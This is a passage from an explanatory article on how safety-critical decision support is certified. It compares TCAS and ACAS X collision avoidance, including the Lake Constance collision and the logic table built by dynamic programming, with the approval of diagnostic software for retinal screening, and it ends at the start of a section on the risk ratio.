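# Machine learning in medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance: how safety-critical decision support is built, tested and approved

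## What these systems do, and how safety-critical equipment is normally approved

A decision support system gives a person advice or a finding to act on. For example, when another aircraft comes too close, the collision-avoidance unit in an airliner issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots follow. Other examples are a program that checks photographs of the retina for signs of disease and a hospital alert that identifies patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For decades, engineers wrote the rules in such systems by hand. Many newer systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour an algorithm has fitted to data, and some take their advice from a table that a computer has produced by optimisation.

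A wrong answer from any of these systems can kill. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls a system safety-critical if its failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Its examples include aircraft collision avoidance and diagnostic imaging. Regulators in aviation and medicine examine such equipment before it goes into use. Their procedures developed for products whose makers could write down what the product should do, which is harder for components that learn from data.

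### A resolution advisory and a diagnostic finding

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard were converging near Lake Constance, both at 36,000 feet. Each carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the events to the second. At 21:34:42 both crews received a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft was near. Seven seconds later the controller in Zurich, who had not noticed the conflict in time, told the Tupolev crew to descend. At 21:34:56 each TCAS unit issued a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot. The Boeing's was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb. The Boeing crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds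 later and descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the resolution advisories, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

The two advisories were in opposite directions, as they should be. The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and one crew's decision to follow it against the advisory. It also found that the published rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Unclear rules can give a crew reason to act against a correct advisory, so the system's safety depends on more than the advice it gives.

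TCAS has no learned component. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as a collection of hand-written rules. The unit extends both flight paths in a straight line. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that still achieves a required minimum separation, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster".

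In the medical case, a woman with diabetes visits her local clinic, where a nurse photographs both her retinas and a program reports whether they show disease that needs a specialist. If they do, she gets an appointment at an eye hospital; otherwise, she comes back in a year. If the program misses the disease, nobody at the clinic knows, and her sight could deteriorate before she returns.

Two proportions describe how well such a test separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If 1,000 people are screened, 100 of them have the disease, and both figures are 90%, the program finds 90 of the sick and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of all referrals are false alarms. A maker can usually raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold at which the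 program reports disease, but this reduces specificity. Collision avoidance has the same trade-off. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has issued many nuisance alerts as traffic has grown denser, and such alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system.

The errors otherwise have little in common. For jet transports, Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that is roughly one collision every nine years. A single collision can kill everybody on both aircraft. The pilots have seconds to act, and everyone learns the outcome immediately. A diagnostic program with 90% sensitivity routinely misses one sick person in ten. Each miss harms one patient, but the harm often goes unnoticed for months, and by then it may be hard to connect it with the missed finding.

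Mid-air collisions are too rare to serve as a measure, so aviation counts a more frequent event, the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these dimensions to a study group that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up in 1969. The group used pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses during 1968. The dimensions are therefore a convention with a rough empirical basis, and according to the same paper, they may not suit small drones, whose wingspan may be a metre or less. Medicine has plenty of errors to count, but someone must first establish the true diagnosis by a separate route, such as a biopsy, a panel of specialists or a period of follow-up. Researchers call the result the reference standard, and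 it can also be wrong.

### Conventional certification in aviation

Approval of airborne equipment begins with how it could do harm. The FAA's final rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes a system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the design meets its safety requirements. Under the guideline for this work, ARP4761A, engineers list each function of the system and ask what happens if it stops, gives a wrong result or runs out of control. They then grade each failure from "catastrophic" down to "no safety effect" and set a maximum probability per flight hour for it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) shows how the grade depends on the use, with the example of a program that recognises which lights are attached to an aircraft's computers. Failing to detect any of them has no safety effect in cabin lighting,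 because the emergency lights still work, but is hazardous in emergency lighting.

The severity then governs how much evidence the developer must produce. Under ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers turn the assessment into system requirements and an architecture, with backup units and monitors where they need them, and assign each item a design assurance level from A to E. DO-178C covers the software and DO-254 the complex hardware. For transport aircraft the levels line up like this:

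| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Target probability of that failure per flight hour | Structural coverage under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | None |
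| E | No safety effect | None | None |

These documents describe ways to comply with the law but are not legally binding themselves. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes acceptable ways to comply with the rule on aircraft equipment and states that others are possible. An applicant who proposes a new one risks the authority rejecting it.

Software requirements come in layers. For the five-second pilot reaction in TCAS, for example, a system-level requirement might be that advisories must allow for a human response. A high-level software requirement would set the delay at five seconds, a low-level one would specify where the calculation uses it, and a few lines of code would implement it. The developer records the links between these layers so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to its requirement. The developer must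 remove or justify any line that has no requirement. Luettig and colleagues note that at level D the developer may only need to give this assurance for the high-level requirements, while from level C upwards it extends to every layer.

Testers derive cases from each requirement, using both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those cases exercise. Any code left unexercised points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Level A software requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning that tests must show that each condition in a decision affects the result by itself. For example, suppose a line of code raises an alert if the time to closest approach is short *and* the projected miss distance is small. One test makes both conditions true and should produce an alert. A second test makes only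 the time condition false, and a third makes only the distance condition false. Neither should produce an alert.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe states the logic behind the scheme as a condition. The system is correct if, whenever it runs from starting conditions ψ, it finishes in a state that meets requirement φ. Goodloe calls a requirement precise enough to serve as φ an actionable specification. Such a requirement also defines wrong behaviour, so a tester can judge any output.

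### The routes for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no application. Software that supports a diagnosis usually belongs in class II or III. In 2016 Congress removed some programs from the FDA's authority, on conditions that include that clinicians can review the basis of the advice, but programs that analyse medical images are still regulated as devices.

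Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) application. The maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate and can take the De Novo route. The FDA decides whether general rules, plus special controls written for that kind of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. If they do, the device starts a new category and can serve as the predicate for competitors' devices. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval. The maker must prove that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

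Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial. For software that reports a finding, however, the FDA commonly expects a study that compares the output with a reference standard, in patients whose data was not used in development, and gives the sensitivity and specificity. If the software assists a clinician, the study may compare clinicians' accuracy with and without it. The FDA also reviews how the maker specified and tested the code, but it does not generally set coverage requirements like those in DO-178C. Aviation regulators look mainly at how engineers built the software, while the device routes, for diagnostic programs, give more weight to how often the finished product is right. The evidence a device maker must provide also depends partly on whether something similar is already on sale, which does not affect an aviation assurance level.

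### How much testing can establish

Running the equipment cannot replace the paperwork for the most severe failures, because showing that they are rare enough would take too many trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance is 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, meaning that at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been below 5%.

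A tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure to put the bound at one failure in a billion hours. One unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years to reach that total. The world's jet fleet, flying 75 million hours a year, would take 40 years and would have to use the same version of the software throughout. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested, and lengthen the test by more than half.

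The trials that aviation does rely on support far weaker claims. Luettig and colleagues describe European rules for low-visibility landing under which one accepted method requires at least 46 successful approaches. At the 90% confidence the rules use, n approaches without a failure put an upper bound of about 2.3/n on the failure rate, so 46 show only that the rate is below about 5%.

Hardware engineers achieve very low failure rates by combining parts. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testers can measure directly, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This is harder with software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same input. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure probability to software. A level A program has passed the most demanding set of checks, and the industry accepts that in place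 of a probability nobody could measure. It justifies this largely by the record of aircraft built this way.

Testing can check the accuracy claimed for a diagnostic program. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a maker needs to test the program on about 300 diseased patients without a miss. This is feasible, but if one person in 200 has the disease, finding 300 cases means screening about 60,000 people. Real programs do miss cases, and the study then estimates the miss rate instead of showing that it is below a limit. If a program finds 270 of 300 cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, runs from roughly 86% to 93%. Results for subgroups are less certain. If only 20 of the 300 patients were photographed with a certain camera, the program could detect the disease in all 20 and still have a miss rate of about 15% with that camera.

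The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. For a learned component, this assumption is harder to justify than the arithmetic.

### Where a learned component departs from the scheme

Conventional certification depends on written requirements. Goodloe gives the example of a program that identifies birds. Its developer may have many gigabytes of labelled photographs but would struggle to write a specification of what a hummingbird looks like. Similarly, a manufacturer can write the requirement "detect referable eye disease with 90% sensitivity", but what the disease looks like is defined only implicitly, by the images and the labels that doctors gave them. Errors in the labels therefore become errors in the requirement, and reviewers cannot find them by reading a document.

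Machine learning also weakens traceability. Luettig and colleagues trace high-level requirements to requirements for data and performance, with the data set itself taking the place of the low-level requirements. This leaves a gap between the data and the system's behaviour, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the errors on the training examples are small, and a reviewer cannot tell which requirement any single parameter serves.

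Structural coverage loses most of its meaning for neural networks, the most common kind of learned component. The code that runs a network consists largely of multiplications and additions with few branches, so a handful of inputs executes nearly all of it, whatever the network has learned. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates instead. Goodloe considers that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful, and Luettig and colleagues cite studies in which counting neurons proved a poor substitute for counting lines of code.

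Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a clinic buys a new camera, or a hospital serves older patients than the one that supplied the training images. The error rate rises even though the software has not changed and contains no mistake in the usual sense. Luettig and colleagues compare this to hardware wear because it can develop over time in a system that was sound at delivery, though ageing is not the only cause. Aviation and medicine can both specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. But the conditions in which a model performs well depend on the distribution of its data and may not match that range. The National Academies add that it is hard even to define which images the training data cover, because in raw pixels every picture is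 far from every other, and that present methods have difficulty recognising inputs outside that coverage.

The National Academies observe that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while standards for critical software envisage failure rates below 10⁻⁹. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors per image and the second is a rate of dangerous failures, and a system can survive a misread image if the next one corrects it. The gap is still too wide for better training alone to close. Redundancy can help only if the parts fail independently, and Luettig and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for two models that may share training data or design.

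Regulators have begun to write procedures for some of these problems. The European aviation regulator uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about data, training and the trained model. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan allows the maker of a medical device that uses machine learning to update it within limits agreed beforehand, whereas a change to certified aircraft software requires a new certification.

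These difficulties affect some learned components more than others. Goodloe separates perception tasks, for which a large data set may be the only specification available, from tasks that engineers already know how to solve by conventional means. A monitor can check in flight whether an aircraft has left its permitted area, but not whether a classifier was right to report a Persian cat. Reading a retina or a mammogram is a perception task, whereas collision avoidance is the second kind, because engineers can write and test requirements for distances, speeds and climb rates. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the hand-written rules with a computed table, but the meaning of each input and advisory is known in advance.

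## How ACAS X computes its advice to pilots

ACAS X gives pilots the same kinds of instruction as TCAS but calculates them differently. It uses a stored table, called the logic table, that lists an expected penalty for every advisory in every situation, and it issues the advisory with the lowest one. A computer calculates these penalties beforehand from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

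### The rules in TCAS II

TCAS II is the version that issues resolution advisories, while TCAS I only warns of nearby traffic. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules TCAS II follows. The system divides the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. The result is a time called tau. If the two aircraft are six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, tau is 30 seconds. Tau is misleading when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 30 knots have a tau of one minute, although a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. The system therefore also estimates the time until the intruder enters a safety zone around the aircraft carrying the system, which is shorter than tau. It makes a similar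 check on altitude, and declares a threat only if both checks indicate one.

The unit then chooses between up and down. It generally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it is strongly biased against making the aircraft cross altitudes. If the direction without a crossing gives the required minimum separation, the unit normally takes it even when crossing would give more.

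In the last step, the unit chooses the strength of the advisory. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the unit has already chosen a downward advisory. It tests four options, from weakest to strongest: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The third is the weakest that achieves 400 feet, so the pilot hears an instruction to descend at that rate. The unit repeats its projections every second and can later strengthen or reverse the advisory.

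All of this relies on a single predicted future. But aircraft turn, level off and respond late, so engineers added rules for those cases over several decades. By 2010, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the logic contained rules "whose justification has been lost", and a correction to one part of the threat check had caused unexpected effects elsewhere. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

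*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision near Lake Constance by recognising that the Tupolev was not complying and reversing the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb. The rules in force did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a modification for this situation.

Nuisance alerts were a more routine problem. Holland and colleagues analysed advisories recorded around busy US airports and found that more than 80% occurred during normal operations. About half came from encounters in which one pilot was keeping 500 feet above or below another aircraft by sight. Straight-line projection makes such alerts likely. For example, when an airliner is descending to level off 1,000 feet above another aircraft, TCAS has no information about the planned level-off, so it projects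 the descent through the other aircraft's altitude. Designers of systems with a single projected path also tend to enlarge the protected zone to allow for deviations, which produces more alerts. Smith (2013) reports that TCAS alerts so frequently on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its resolution advisories.

### The model behind the table

The FAA began formal research on a replacement in 2009. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An MDP consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and costs. The state must contain everything needed to predict what could happen next.

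Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, give the full specification of a research version. Its state has five variables, and the vertical logic of ACAS X uses essentially the same five. A computer cannot store a cost for every possible altitude, so the designers chose a grid of values:

| Variable | Values on the grid | Number of values |
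|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference between the aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 feet | 21 |
| Vertical rate of own aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Vertical rate of intruder | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory, with the seconds left until the pilot responds | One value for each combination | 23 |

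Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 8.7 million states. A sixth variable with 21 values would raise the total to 183 million, so the designers had to keep the list short. They left out horizontal positions and speeds because a climb or descent does not change them. Choosing a vertical advisory requires only the time until the horizontal motion brings the aircraft together, which one variable can represent. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos developed this division between what an advisory can and cannot control into a general method in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*.

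The actions are the advisories, plus the option of issuing none. In the research version, the first advisory can be to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it. ACAS Xa, the member of the family meant to replace TCAS, uses the same wider set of advisories as TCAS, including instructions to level off or not to climb.

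The transition probabilities describe how each aircraft may move during the next second. An aircraft that is not following an advisory receives a random vertical acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and, in the research version, a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. Most accelerations are therefore small, but a sudden climb remains possible. An aircraft that is following an advisory accelerates towards the advised vertical rate once the pilot has responded.

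The simplest pilot model assumes that every pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer if the logic is optimised for a fixed response and real pilots deviate from it. ACAS X therefore uses a random delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but a fifth of pilots would start in the first second and about a tenth would still not have started after ten.

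Finally, the designers assign a numerical penalty, called a cost, to each event they want to avoid. In the research version, the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. Each second without an advisory brings a reward of 0.0001, which makes the system more likely to end an advisory once the danger is over. With these values, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the figures somewhat arbitrarily.

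Later teams adjusted the costs by trial and error. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions produced over fifteen months. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them were instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. The next versions replaced many climbs and descents with milder advisories. The table is therefore optimal only for a cost function that people revised until they accepted the resulting behaviour.

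### Working backwards from the closest approach

Once the model is complete, a computer finds the best action in each state by dynamic programming, which solves the problem from the end. At the moment of closest approach the outcome is known. One second earlier, the computer can work out the expected cost of each action from the outcomes it may lead to. It then uses those results for the second before that, and so on. The calculation rests on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

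Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action and k is the number of steps left. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, and Jₖ₋₁(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ with one step fewer. Σ adds the products of T(s, a, s′) and Jₖ₋₁(s′) over all possible next states, and minₐ takes the smallest total cost over all actions. The calculation starts with J₀(s), which is 1 if the aircraft are in an NMAC at closest approach and 0 otherwise.

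As a small example, let h be our aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder, in whole units. If h is 0 when no time steps are left, the aircraft collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 0.05. Without an advisory, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 per step, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With "climb", h rises by 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. With "descend", h falls by 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same.

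Suppose the aircraft are level with each other, at h = 0, with one step left. Without an advisory they collide if h stays at 0, so the expected cost is 0.50. With "climb" they collide only if the climb has no effect, so the expected cost is 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. Alerting has the lower expected cost, so J₁(0) is 0.25. At h = +1 the expected cost is 0.25 without an advisory, because the aircraft may drift down to 0, and 0.05 with "climb". So J₁(+1) is 0.05, and by symmetry J₁(−1) is also 0.05.

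With two steps left at h = 0, doing nothing leads to one of those three states. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.15. "Climb" costs 0.05 now, then leads to +1 with probability 0.8 or stays at 0, which gives 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.14. Continuing in this way produces a miniature logic table:

| Steps left | h | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
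| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Climb |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | +1 | 0.088 | 0.06 | 0.26 | Climb |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.126 | 0.126 | No advisory |
| 3 | +1 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.174 | No advisory |

With three steps left, waiting has the lower expected cost even though the aircraft are exactly level. A climb would reduce the expected later cost from 0.10 to 0.076, but this reduction of 0.024 is less than the advisory's own cost of 0.05. With two steps left, the reduction is 0.06, slightly more than the advisory's cost. The timing follows from the probabilities and costs, not from a written rule about when to wait, and changing either could change it.

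The full calculation has the same form. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the possible paths through their model outnumbered the particles in the universe, yet the computation took about ten minutes on one processor thread. Dynamic programming avoids listing the paths because it needs only the costs one step ahead. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

Plots of the optimised logic also show that when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the system alerts later than it would if the intruder were somewhat higher or lower. It waits because random movement will probably make either climbing or descending clearly better, and an early advisory might have to be reversed. According to the 2012 article, this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

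In the simplified model, pilots always take five seconds to respond, so the plots show no new advisories in the last five seconds, when a pilot could not act on one in time. If some pilots in the model can respond faster, the advisories extend into those seconds.

### Choosing an advisory in flight

Once a second during a flight, the onboard computer estimates the state from its sensors and looks up the costs in the table, without doing any optimisation. The true state usually lies between grid points, so the computer takes a weighted average of the costs at the surrounding points. Advisories such as "climb" and "descend" cannot be averaged, so the table stores a cost for every available action in each state, as the miniature table does.

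In one simulated encounter from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. The aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS first advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the vertical separation was only 94 feet. A single encounter cannot show which system is safer, and the 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues includes an encounter that TCAS resolved but an early version of the optimised logic did not.

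The position and speed of the intruder are also uncertain. Transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and the aircraft's antenna measures direction poorly. TCAS works with a single best estimate of the state. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, which is called a belief state. It then applies a method called QMDP, after Q, a common symbol for the value of taking an action in a state. The method multiplies the cost of an action in each possible state by the probability of that state and adds the results:

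expected cost of a = Σₛ b(s) × J(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that s is the true state, and J(s, a) is the stored cost of action a in that state. The system selects the action with the lowest sum.

In the miniature example, suppose one step is left and the belief assigns probability 0.6 to h = +1 (the aircraft is above the intruder) and 0.4 to h = −1 (it is below). "Climb" has a cost of 0.05 if the aircraft is above the intruder and 0.85 if it is below, because it would probably climb into the intruder. The average cost of "climb" is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The average for "descend" is 0.53. Doing nothing has a cost of 0.25 in either state, so no advisory is best. A system that considered only the most likely state would have advised a climb. If better measurements change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average cost of "climb" falls to 0.13 and it becomes the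 best choice.

QMDP is an approximation that accounts for the present uncertainty but evaluates later outcomes as if the system will know the exact state from the next step onwards. It therefore ignores the value of any information an action might reveal, which makes it unsuitable for problems where gathering information matters. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued in 2010 that this weakness matters little in collision avoidance, because a climb or descent has a negligible effect on how well the sensors can locate the intruder. The approximation may still rate waiting slightly too favourably when the measurements stay poor.

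Some requirements do not fit easily into the table, so ACAS X handles them by adding penalties during the lookup. Katz and colleagues give the example of a penalty that discourages descents near the ground. ACAS X also uses penalties to coordinate two equipped aircraft. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other then adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the message. TCAS uses the same order, so the two systems can work together.

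When there are several intruders, ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible advisory for each intruder separately. It then selects the advisory whose highest cost across the intruders is lowest. TCAS instead chooses an advisory for each intruder and uses further rules to resolve any conflict between those advisories.

### The ACAS X family

The same method can produce tables for aircraft that could not follow TCAS advisories. ACAS Xa is for airliners and other large aircraft. ACAS Xo adds tables for particular procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the system applies the procedure's table to that aircraft and the Xa logic to all other traffic.

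ACAS Xu is for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and the air taxis planned for cities. Many of these aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so the systems advise lower vertical rates and can also advise turns. Advising turns requires a different table, with seven variables instead of five. Katz and colleagues list them as distance, bearing, relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. The size of such tables is one reason researchers have tried to replace them with neural networks.

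An early plan also included ACAS Xp, a variant for light aircraft. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), it would track threats passively, using the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

### Whether ACAS X is machine learning

Sources differ in how they describe the method ACAS X uses. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a Massachusetts computing centre's page that appears under Lincoln Laboratory's name, says the systems "use machine learning to optimize traffic alerts". The technical papers mostly refer to dynamic programming, optimisation and decision theory.

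To produce the logic table, the designers specified how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how heavily to penalize each event, and a computer calculated the best action under those assumptions. This is not machine learning in the usual sense of fitting a model to examples, because nobody trained the table on recorded encounters labelled with the correct advisory. Running the same program again with the same inputs would produce the same table.

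ACAS X is more closely related to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trying them and observing the rewards. Both use Markov decision processes (MDPs) and the Bellman equation. A reinforcement learning system normally has to learn from experience because the transition probabilities are unknown, but the designers of ACAS X supplied them. Kochenderfer and colleagues considered learning while in use unsuitable for equipment that must be standardised and certified, because the equipment's behaviour would keep changing. They allowed that engineers could use similar techniques to find a policy during development, then freeze and test it.

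Engineers use recorded data in two parts of ACAS X's development. First, they can estimate some numbers in the model, such as the typical size of random accelerations, from radar recordings. This fitting is small in scale, and each number has a physical meaning that a specialist can check. Second, teams test the system on simulated encounters drawn from encounter models. An algorithm fitted the main US encounter models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. These models are learned components in the full sense, but they are not installed on the aircraft.

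A program that learns to read retinal photographs can learn mistakes from its labels, or miss a kind of disease that was rare in its training data. The ACAS X table has no labels and covers every point on its grid, but it can still give poor advice if its assumptions are wrong, for example if pilots respond more slowly or ignore advisories more often than the model allows. Testing could also miss such a fault if the encounter model misrepresents real traffic.

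### Reviewing a table of numbers

The main objection to this design is that people cannot read its logic. An engineer can look at a TCAS rule and ask why it is there, but an entry in the logic table is a number that no requirement specifies. Kochenderfer and colleagues raised this problem in their 2010 proposal, noting that an engineer may not be able to understand the logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that generated it. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) reports that regulators and operators are often wary of directly optimised logic because it seems complex and unpredictable. The paper proposes optimising only the parameters of a simpler logic that people already trust, which keeps the rules readable but restricts the solutions that the computer can find.

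The designers of ACAS X reply that reviewers should examine the model and the costs, which are much shorter than the table and can be compared with flight data. They also say the table is easier to implement and update than the long set of rules in TCAS, which each manufacturer had to turn into code. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, authorities can standardise and certify one table and give it to every manufacturer. Each manufacturer then writes little code of its own, which leaves less room for mistakes, and a later update can replace the table without changing the code.

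The designers plot the best action so that reviewers can see how the system behaves. Each plot shows altitude difference against time, with the other three variables held fixed. Covering the research version's whole grid would take 10,143 plots (21 × 21 × 23), so people can inspect only a sample. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used a computer, which can go through the whole grid, to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from states across the grid.

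The reply is convincing about errors in copying or coding the logic, and TCAS was also hard to understand once the reasons for some of its rules had been lost. The reply is less convincing about errors in the model. A mistaken assumption about pilots affects millions of entries in the table, and none of them looks wrong by itself. Checking the table against the model it came from cannot reveal such an error, so the designers also had to test ACAS X on encounters from other sources, in simulation and in flight.

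## How ACAS X was tested and approved, and its limits in service

Most of the evidence for the safety of ACAS X comes from simulated encounters. Engineers can run millions of them, including ones too dangerous to fly, and can repeat each encounter with TCAS, with ACAS X or with no system. The results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is, so the engineers needed an accurate model of how aircraft move near each other.

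### Building the encounters

Katz and colleagues describe how engineers built encounter models from nine months of US radar tracks. The engineers searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution must preserve the relationships between variables. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would put slow light aircraft at airliners' cruising altitudes.

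The engineers represented the distribution as a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables linked to it. Algorithms can infer these links from the data. An encounter model usually combines one network for the aircraft's starting positions and speeds with another for how these change from one moment to the next. The computer draws a starting situation from the first network, then applies the second repeatedly until it has two complete flight paths.

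When two aircraft are under air traffic control, their paths depend on each other because a controller may turn one to keep it away from the other, so the model generates both paths together. If both pilots are flying visually without a controller's help, the model can generate the paths separately and then combine them. There is little recorded traffic for new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, so experts have to supply some of the probabilities.

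Another drawback of recorded traffic is that many of the pilots were already responding to TCAS. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, fitted a European model to more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016, according to its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). Its analysts removed the effect of any resolution advisory on the flight path, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would have started avoiding each other before the system under test had advised anything.

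### The risk ratio

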